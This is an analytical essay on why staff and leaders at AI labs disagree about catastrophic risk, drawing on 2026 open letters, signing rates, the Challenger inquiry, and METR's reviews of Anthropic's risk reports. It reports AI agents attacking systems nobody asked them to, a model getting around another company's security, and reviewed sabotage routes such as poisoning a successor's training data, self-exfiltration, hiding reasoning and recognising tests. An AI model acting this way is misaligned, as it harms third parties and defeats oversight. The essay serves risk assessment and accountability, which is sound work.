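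None of these conditions holds in the dispute over AI. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner already disagreed before either worked at OpenAI, putting the risk at 65% and 0.5% respectively. Most lab leaders don't publish their estimates, so their rivals can't learn from them. An Anthropic researcher who suspects Altman of protecting OpenAI's sales won't treat his calm about the risk as evidence that it is low. Hardly anyone revises probabilities as exactly as the theorem requires.

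Lasting disagreement between labs therefore suggests some cause besides private evidence, because people who trusted each other and had the same prior beliefs would treat each other's estimates as evidence and revise their own. It doesn't prove that anyone is lying or foolish.

### What the leaders have said

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, TIME reported. Their views since then are hard to compare because they have discussed different topics. In the table, Amodei's position comes from *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) and Altman's from *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (TMZ, 2026).

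| Company | Leader's statement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, September 2026: in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of badly aligned AI agents could be able to take over the internet | Perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage at first, and more later |
| OpenAI | Altman, July 2026: AI probably won't kill everyone, though he wouldn't rule it out or give a number | Extinction, with no date |
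| Google DeepMind | Hassabis, May 2023: extinction risk should be a global priority | How much attention the risk deserves, not how likely it is |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, September 2026: labs have a "strong natural incentive" to align their models | Whether the market will make AI safe |
| xAI | Elon Musk, September 2026: responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown | Policy |

Nobody in the table gives a probability, and only Altman says whether he thinks extinction is likely. Amodei may agree with him about that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make AI's risks "very small". He sounded more worried in September because he was describing what could happen if companies didn't slow down.

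Anthropic also warned potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its leaked prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). This is weak evidence of what its leaders believe, because companies list many unlikely risks in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits.

The clearest split is between Amodei and Zuckerberg. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that people won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask, so labs will have to fix them. He added that Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without calling on anyone else to do the same. Customers put some pressure on labs, but they can't reject a fault that a model hides from them, and in July the models harmed other companies, not their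 own users.

Zuckerberg said that Meta devotes a large majority of its computing power to serving people, not to racing towards AI that improves itself. If so, he may have seen less of what worries Amodei, and their disagreement could be sincere. His position also suits a company that wants to keep building without new rules.

A Chinese lab would be an especially useful comparison. Its staff have different investors and a different government, and probably move in different social circles, so it would be harder to attribute any agreement with Anthropic to a shared culture. The Chinese government objected in September to Amodei's call to curb China's AI development, but that is weak evidence of how worried Chinese developers are about catastrophic risk.

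### People who have worked at more than one lab

Coxon, who has worked at both labs, found the stakes "well-understood" at Anthropic but not "deeply internalized" by many at OpenAI (TechSpot, 2026). Culture or hiring probably explains much of the difference if both labs have similar evidence.

But this is the impression of one person who had spent only about four months at Anthropic. Other people who changed jobs described no such contrast. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) quotes Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic and called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. OpenAI's Jason Wolfe didn't know what probability to put on literal extinction, but called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying".

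Hiring could still make Anthropic's staff more worried on average than OpenAI's, even if both had seen the same test results. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many had joined because of some responsible or positive practice it was known for. People who already feared AI would be especially likely to choose an employer for that reason.

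### Counting signatures

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter of 28 July 2026 covers far more people. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

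*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the signature list from that day, with 1,134 names or anonymous entries. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi, gives headcounts that Andrew Trask collected from LinkedIn on the same date. Dividing signatures by headcount gives a signing rate for each of three companies.

| Company | Signatures | Headcount | Signing rate |
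|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | No figure for its AI staff | Unknown |

Google's rate is the least reliable of the three because the headcount is roughly Google DeepMind's, but the signers include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's true rate is therefore probably lower than 1.9%, and the rate for all of Google is far lower.

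Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, but they may not be three times as worried. Both companies employ many people who do no AI work. Some of them signed, including an Anthropic recruiter, but others may never have seen the letter. Even if only technical staff had signed, their share of Anthropic's workforce would have to be three times their share of OpenAI's to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely, though a smaller difference could explain part of it.

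The organisers' contacts probably mattered too. The post on thezvi suggests the organisers concentrated on senior people, and an invitation from a colleague is more persuasive than a link on social media. An organiser with many friends at Anthropic would collect more signatures there even if opinion were the same at every lab. Some people also needed more time to sign, since Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

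Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which made signing safer for their staff. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Company support therefore can't easily explain the gap between the two companies' signing rates, although Amodei's own signature may have encouraged Anthropic's staff. Company support could help explain why Google's rate was lower than OpenAI's.

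The biggest limitation is that people with very different views could sign the same letter. Dean Ball of OpenAI didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary, but he signed because he thought companies needed a plan in case it was. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thought people had to coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Someone even more worried than Gao might have refused, since the letter doesn't mention extinction. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, welcomed the letter but accused its drafters of "softpedaling".

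The signing rates are therefore fairly good evidence that support for preparing a slowdown was more common at Anthropic than at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence of how likely staff at either company think a catastrophe is.

Staff signatures can also differ from what a company's leader says. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed in July, but Zuckerberg rejected an industry-wide slowdown in September. Their positions are compatible, because someone can want the tools for a slowdown without wanting to use them. The pattern was reversed at xAI, where staff were conspicuously missing from the signers, according to the post on thezvi, but Musk later welcomed Amodei's proposal.

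### Whether different results explain the differences

Insiders could reply that they mainly see their own lab's results, so honest people at different labs will reach different conclusions. For example, an Anthropic researcher may have watched a model hide its reasoning, while a Meta researcher may have watched a weaker model follow instructions.

The July break-ins allow a rough check. OpenAI's models had caused the most alarming known incident of the year, and OpenAI's staff were best placed to learn the details. If a lab's own results mattered most, OpenAI's staff might have been more willing than Anthropic's to sign a week after the disclosure, but they signed at a third of the rate. This doesn't refute the reply, because perhaps few OpenAI employees knew more than the company published, and Anthropic's staff had seen their own models do more and more of the company's research.

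Outsiders can test whether labs disagree about risk because they have seen different results. If so, their views should move closer together when they publish those results. Publication should change their views much less if the disagreement comes from hiring or culture.

### Whether views drew closer during 2026

Lab leaders' public positions moved closer in 2026, at least on what to do. In January, according to Semafor, Amodei described disaster as plausible but not inevitable and urged democracies to move quickly as well as carefully. In July, Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. By mid-September, Amodei was calling for slower progress, and Altman agreed that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of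 AI to humanity* (2026). On 23 September, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI could threaten humanity without safeguards* (Compton and Lachter, 2026) reported that both men had urged world leaders to cooperate on AI.

Shared evidence explains part of this. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked systems nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that every lab should act as if the breach had happened to it. A rival's published results therefore helped change his view, which is what we would expect if the reply about different evidence is right.

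But the breach can't be the whole explanation, because Axios reported that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism on 4 June, more than a month before the breach became public. Shared evidence also didn't persuade everyone. Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown six weeks after Meta disclosed, in early August, that one of its own models had got around another company's security.

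Competition also gives every lab a reason to support a common slowdown in public. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, but a common slowdown spreads the burden. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leader might want a slowdown to protect its position. Altman and Musk also responded favourably, but companies that are behind might want the leader to slow down so they can catch up. Self-interest could explain support from any of them, so we can't tell from their business positions which of them believe the danger is real.

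Political pressure produced an even broader agreement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that companies making safe products should "run as fast as they can". Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Since people who disagreed this much could all support the accord, a company's signature is almost no evidence of how its leaders see catastrophic risk.

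Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions" is somewhat better evidence, because delay can be costly. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, which would make waiting easier. The New York Times had also just reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings.

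The letter's 267 anonymous signers got no public credit, so their support suggests that the agreement wasn't purely for show, though friends or managers could still have influenced them. An independent group could better test whether evidence or pressure explains the agreement by anonymously asking staff at every lab, including Chinese ones, how likely AI is to kill over a tenth of humanity by 2036, and repeating the question after each major disclosure. If new evidence is changing minds, the anonymous answers should move closer together too, whereas pressure on companies might change only what their leaders say in public.

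## Comparing executives with technical staff

A lab's public position on risk comes mostly from its executives, and its researchers may see the danger differently. Comparing the two groups helps separate knowledge from bias, because they differ in their evidence and their interests. A chief executive hears from every team and knows the company's plans, but mostly reads summaries and has to keep investors confident. A researcher may read the raw records of a model misbehaving without knowing what other teams have found. Like executives, researchers usually own stock, but few have to answer for the company in public.

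Knowledge and bias could each make executives either calmer or more worried than technical staff, so the direction of the difference isn't enough to tell them apart. Executives might be calmer because they know about safeguards that a particular researcher hasn't heard of, or because they have a product to sell. They might be more worried because they see every team's incidents, or because investors are impressed by powerful technology. If the difference comes from knowledge, an executive and a researcher who have read the same records should give similar estimates. If bias is at work, a gap should remain even then, and executives may sound different in public than in private.

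### NASA's engineers and managers

The best-documented case of such a gap comes from the space shuttle. In January 1986 Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lower ones. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

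Past failures supported the higher figures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, since engineers find and fix many faults on early flights. With special care with parts and inspection, NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle also had two boosters, which doubled the risk.

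NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no people. They wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He also asked why their figure was so far from the engineers' own if they were relying on engineering judgement.

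He found a similar spread for the shuttle's main engines.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance that the main engines cause a mission to fail |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that period. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one surprise. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implied at least a 1 in 500 chance of a surprise per engine per mission, not counting the faults NASA already knew about.

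Rank doesn't explain all the differences in the table. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines as well as anyone, yet their estimate was 33 times lower than the Marshall engineers' estimate and closer to management's. They may have had good technical reasons, but they also worked for the company that sold the engines. Technical staff can share their employer's interests, so outsiders shouldn't assume a lab's researchers are neutral just because they aren't executives.

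More information wouldn't necessarily have corrected the managers either, since officials had already drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate measurement. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a third of the radius of one of the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

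NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before retiring the fleet in 2011 and lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, or about one per 68 flights. The 110 flights after Challenger are a fairer test of the estimates, because Feynman interviewed some of the engineers after the accident, when they may have been gloomier. The chance of losing at least one more shuttle in those flights was 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it was 1 in 100,000. Columbia's loss in 2003 was therefore strong evidence against the managers' estimate, even though NASA had redesigned the booster joints after Challenger.

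Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government funding, or they may have believed the figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. He didn't decide between these, but either way the managers, who had the widest view of the programme, were the least accurate about its main danger.

### Senior people at AI labs

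The evidence from AI labs is more mixed. According to a September Axios report, Marks wrote that employees are generally more concerned the more senior they are. TechSpot attributed this remark to Coxon, who had made the slightly different claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If Coxon is right, lab executives may sound like NASA's managers in public while privately agreeing with the engineers. That would be evidence of strategic reassurance, though outsiders have only Coxon's account of those conversations.

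*Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported in November, however, that several other employees felt executives had become out of touch with the severity of the risks. This need not contradict Marks, who wrote about senior employees, a group that includes many researchers with no say over company strategy. An executive can also be very afraid of superintelligence in general but know little about recent test results. OpenAI's leaders failed to recognise the warning signs before the July break-ins, although some of their staff had seen them. Feynman's second explanation, poor communication, fits that failure well.

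Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is an especially useful witness because he is both an executive and a researcher. He published an essay called "An Alien Mind" shortly before Coxon resigned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, quotes his account of a night in mid-2023 when early results from a secret project convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office wondering how to alert everyone else. Those results led to reasoning models like o1, which outsiders could try a year later. So he had seen a real advance, though he gave this account in hindsight.

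His newer claim is harder to check. He wrote that "internal results" made him strongly expect that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly drives its own development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that he also believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that wider measures were also needed.

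Pachocki was asking for caution while leading research towards the ability that worried him most. He thought OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research, but said it was giving priority to self-improvement and to AI that does alignment research. He may be right that people will need such AI to make later systems safe.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. In it, he explained why he now wanted a slowdown, though he had thought one made little sense in 2023. He argued that 2023 models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them to make later AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

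Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. In November, Amodei reported that evaluators had started work. He also proposed laws including "speed limits" on self-improvement, but still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

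Amodei and Coxon were at opposite ends of Anthropic's hierarchy, but they largely agreed about the danger. paddo reports that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed with him. Ma (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that both expected frightening capabilities within about a year. Coxon gave his forecast the day after Amodei's essay appeared and referred to the essay, so the forecasts aren't independent.

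They disagreed more about what to do. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) traces his dispute with Anthropic's leaders to whether the United States and China could ever negotiate a way out of their race. Working at a lab teaches people little about that question. Amodei's pessimism about a pause also suits a company that wants to keep building, so bias is a more plausible explanation for his choice of remedy than for his fear.

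### The employee letters of 2024

Executives' support for a slowdown is recent, and in two letters from 2024, staff took a public position before most of their employers did. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that the companies had important information about risk and little obligation to share it. They said whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly covered illegal acts, and many of the dangers weren't yet regulated.

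The signers asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other channels had failed. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

In September 2024 more than 100 current and former lab employees urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans, and would have let the state sue over severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill later that month.

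The signers who held stock were supporting a law that their employers thought would hurt business, so self-interest doesn't easily explain their position. But they were a small, self-selected share of the workforce. A company could also oppose the bill without thinking the risk was low, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules instead. The split is better evidence that the two sides disagreed about regulation than that they estimated the risk of catastrophe differently.

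Lobbying remains a useful check on what executives say. In September 2026, the New York politician Alex Bores accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, Axios reported. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

### Why staff views are hard to see

Confidentiality terms stop employees from sharing test results, training methods and internal messages, the information outsiders most need. Until May 2024, OpenAI also asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, like the one Kokotajlo refused. It dropped these agreements after press reports about them.

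Employees may also fear for their jobs. Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI fired him in 2024 partly because he had sent its board a memo about poor security. OpenAI denied that his concerns were the reason. Colleagues can't tell who is right, and some will keep quiet. California's SB 53 now protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to their managers or the authorities, but it doesn't protect them if they post about it on X.

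Journalists get around some of this by promising anonymity, but anonymity also hides the speaker's rank, team and access. A reader of the November report can't tell whether the employees who called executives out of touch had worked on the models in question or had only heard about them from colleagues.

Vague wording also makes claims about insiders' views hard to compare. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (February 2026) stated that most people at these companies remained bullish about steering AI without damage to society, but cited no survey. In September, a researcher who had recently left a lab told CNN, as quoted by Slashdot, that a majority of people in that community would say there is "some chance of it killing everyone". Both statements could be true, since someone who puts the risk at 2% can still be optimistic.

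Technical staff also have personal interests at stake. The same researcher expected self-improving AI to weaken employees' bargaining power, because models could replace many of them. A slowdown would protect their jobs and influence as well as everyone's safety. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival. He may well mean it, but unlike Coxon, he hasn't had to give up his equity.

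### A survey by rank and team

An anonymous survey of risk views across labs could also compare executives with researchers if it recorded each person's rank and team. The organisers would need to ask which unreleased models people had used, which incident reports they had read, roughly how much of their wealth was in company stock, and what they had believed before joining. Each lab has few executives, so the organisers would have to combine executives' answers across companies to keep them anonymous.

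Asking about access matters because comparing ranks alone can mislead. Suppose everyone who has read the incident reports puts the risk at 12%, and everyone who hasn't puts it at 4%, whatever their rank. If three-quarters of executives and a quarter of researchers have read them, executives will average 10% and researchers 6%. Rank would seem to explain the difference, even though it came entirely from who had read the reports.

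| Survey result | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| The gap between ranks disappears among people who have read the same reports | Executives and staff have different information |
| The gap remains, and estimates follow stock holdings at every rank | Money influences their views |
| Executives' anonymous estimates differ sharply from their public statements | Executives are choosing their words for effect |
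| Estimates differ more between teams than between ranks | Each team's work or hiring shapes its views |

Teams are worth comparing too, because Feynman found large differences between them at NASA. He criticised the work on the boosters and engines but praised the checking of the shuttle's software, where a separate group tested each program as a demanding customer would. A lab could similarly have a realistic security team and a complacent product team under the same executives.

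The survey couldn't fully separate the effect of access from the effect of prior belief, because worried people may be more likely to read incident reports. Labs could help by giving the reports to a random group of employees and asking for their estimates before and after reading them. The organisers could also ask executives to guess the median answer among their technical staff. If the guesses were far too low, that would support the employees who told Axios that their leaders were out of touch.

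## Seeing whether outsiders change their minds when shown the evidence

Giving incident reports to outsiders would test the knowledge explanation more directly than giving them to a random group of employees, which would show how the reports affect people who already work at a lab. If insiders are unusually worried or unusually calm because of what they have seen, outsiders who see the same evidence should move towards the insiders' views. The nearest real cases are a few outside reviewers whom labs have let in, and panels of forecasters whose views researchers tracked as public evidence grew.

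### How much of the gap closes

The share of the gap closed is

1 − (gap afterwards ÷ gap beforehand)

where the gap is the difference between the two groups' typical estimates. Suppose insiders put the risk at 12% and outsiders put it at 4%. If the outsiders read the insiders' evidence and move to 8% while the insiders stay at 12%, the gap shrinks from 8 points to 4, so half of it has closed.

Researchers need to ask both groups for their risk estimates before and after the outsiders see the evidence. If outsiders moved from 4% to 8% while insiders moved from 12% to 16%, the gap would still be 8 points even though the outsiders had doubled their estimate. The gap can also close because insiders lower theirs, which doesn't show that their evidence persuaded anyone. Without an earlier estimate from the outsiders, their agreement afterwards means little, because they may have agreed all along.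 It also helps to question some outsiders who don't see the evidence, since a month of frightening news can raise everyone's estimates.

If the evidence closes only a small share of the gap between outsiders' and insiders' estimates, that doesn't prove bias. Suppose the inside evidence triples the odds of catastrophe and has already raised an insider's estimate from 10% to 25%. An outsider who starts at 1% and gives the evidence the same weight will end at about 3%. That closes only 8% of the gap between them, because most of the gap comes from what they believed before seeing the evidence. Differences in tacit judgement could also keep their estimates apart.

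### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to check this conclusion.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique that Hubinger had co-written, sample data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. It also interviewed staff and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It also agreed that each of nine routes to sabotage, including a model poisoning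 its successor's training data and a model copying itself out of the company, added little risk.

Anthropic and METR differed on how much a model's written reasoning reveals. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything that would look wrong to people reading its reasoning. METR considered this unlikely and didn't think it led to much risk.

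Anthropic's staff also changed some of their positions, revising their report in response to an earlier draft of METR's review. That draft listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final review listed 12, three of them significant, partly because of those revisions.

METR later reviewed three more of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its March review covered sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and its May review covered the automated-research report that relied on the survey of 16 employees (METR, 2026). In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July.

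| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's conclusion | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Agreed | The model might not write down its bad reasoning |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk very low, not negligible | Agreed | Alignment tests might miss bad behaviour if the model recognises them |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research very low | Agreed, but not on Anthropic's evidence | The staff survey proved little |
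| November 2026 | Risk from automated research low | Agreed | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

METR reached Anthropic's conclusion all four times, but this supports the insiders less than it seems to. METR didn't publish an estimate from before each review, so nobody can calculate how far its view moved toward Anthropic's, or whether they disagreed to begin with. METR also relied heavily on public evidence. In March, it wrote that it would have been less confident if people hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May, it wrote that on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

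All four reviews tested reassurances about models that already existed, so they don't help in judging Hubinger's 10% estimate, which is about systems nobody has built yet.

METR did similar work across several companies in early 2026. According to URIBurner's machine-written summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found no sign of long-term power-seeking goals in real use or training at any participating company, but acknowledged predictable gaps in monitoring. If the summary is accurate, outsiders with access again reached a fairly reassuring conclusion about existing models.

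### A case where outsiders probably moved

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is a better test, because there is some record of what outsiders expected. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After seeing Anthropic's data, METR settled on an estimate of about 2 times.

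*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed in how they described AI's effect on the speed of research. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2, thought this more likely too high than too low, and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

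If METR's staff began near Greenblatt's figures, they moved roughly all the way to Anthropic's private estimate. This is the clearest case in which private evidence seems to have changed outsiders' views, and it moved them towards faster progress than the lab had publicly admitted. But the starting figure is a guess, because Mowshowitz was describing other people's expectations after the fact and gives no number for METR's team.

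METR also didn't accept everything Anthropic's staff believed. From 12 August to 29 October, its reviewers had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. It gave more weight to Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Under other reasonable assumptions about the tests' difficulty, that estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

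Insiders and reviewers ended up similarly unsure. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. The two groups closed the gap between them by becoming uncertain about the same thing, which was probably the right response to the evidence.

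Outsiders who had read only the public version of the report disagreed about what it meant. Anthropic's policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as before and AI automating research is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) judged in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, though the company's share filing had said only that it might do so imminently. Cotra works at METR but hadn't seen the unredacted report.

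In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's hadn't. Perhaps Anthropic was now getting the same one-off boost a year later, and AI's help with coding had little to do with it. METR had judged, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but nostalgebraist can't check some of its reasons because they are redacted. A good small version of the test would be to show the redacted material to people who favour nostalgebraist's explanation and ask for their estimates before and after.

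### Government testers and rival labs

Governments have also tested models before the public could use them. In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and the British institute tested Claude Mythos in 2026. The institutes measured abilities such as hacking but didn't publish estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Their results can therefore support a lab's claims about what a model can do, but can't show whether the testers became more worried about catastrophe.

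In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic's testers judged OpenAI's o3 at least as well aligned as Claude, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI's testers found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

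The exercise can't show whether inside evidence persuades outsiders, because everyone involved was an insider at one of the companies, and they tested each other's finished models without seeing each other's private records. It is more useful for checking whether staff favour their own company's models, as the underwriters' analysts favoured their own clients. Anthropic's praise of OpenAI's o3 is easier to believe because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest. But this was a single friendly exchange, and each company knew the other would publish too, so it is weak evidence of how they judge rivals the rest of the time.

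### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released figures that labs normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the pretraining loss, or prediction error, of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code that the models hadn't trained on. Pachocki acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more.

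*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The fit left out an internal model that OpenAI also plotted.

The record partly settles the late-2024 argument over whether pretraining had stopped producing gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. So the outsiders who believed that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled seem to have been right at the time, but those who concluded that it could never produce further gains were wrong. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed OpenAI's figures as rare confirmation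 from a closed lab that progress continues.

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information already explained most of the sudden change in 2026. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research paying off at once. On this view, OpenAI was catching up on delayed work, and loss needn't keep falling at the new rate. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of code.

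Other labs can make such records more useful by publishing their own. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He called loss an excellent research tool but noted that it leaves out what models gain from later reinforcement learning.

Nobody asked outsiders for their risk estimates before and after these releases, so the releases' effect on fears of catastrophe is unknown. Most published reactions matched what the person already thought about the pace of progress. Loss is also only indirectly related to danger. As the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

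### Nine months of public news

Unlike these releases, the LEAP panel provides before-and-after figures, although its members saw only public evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have affected society by 2040.

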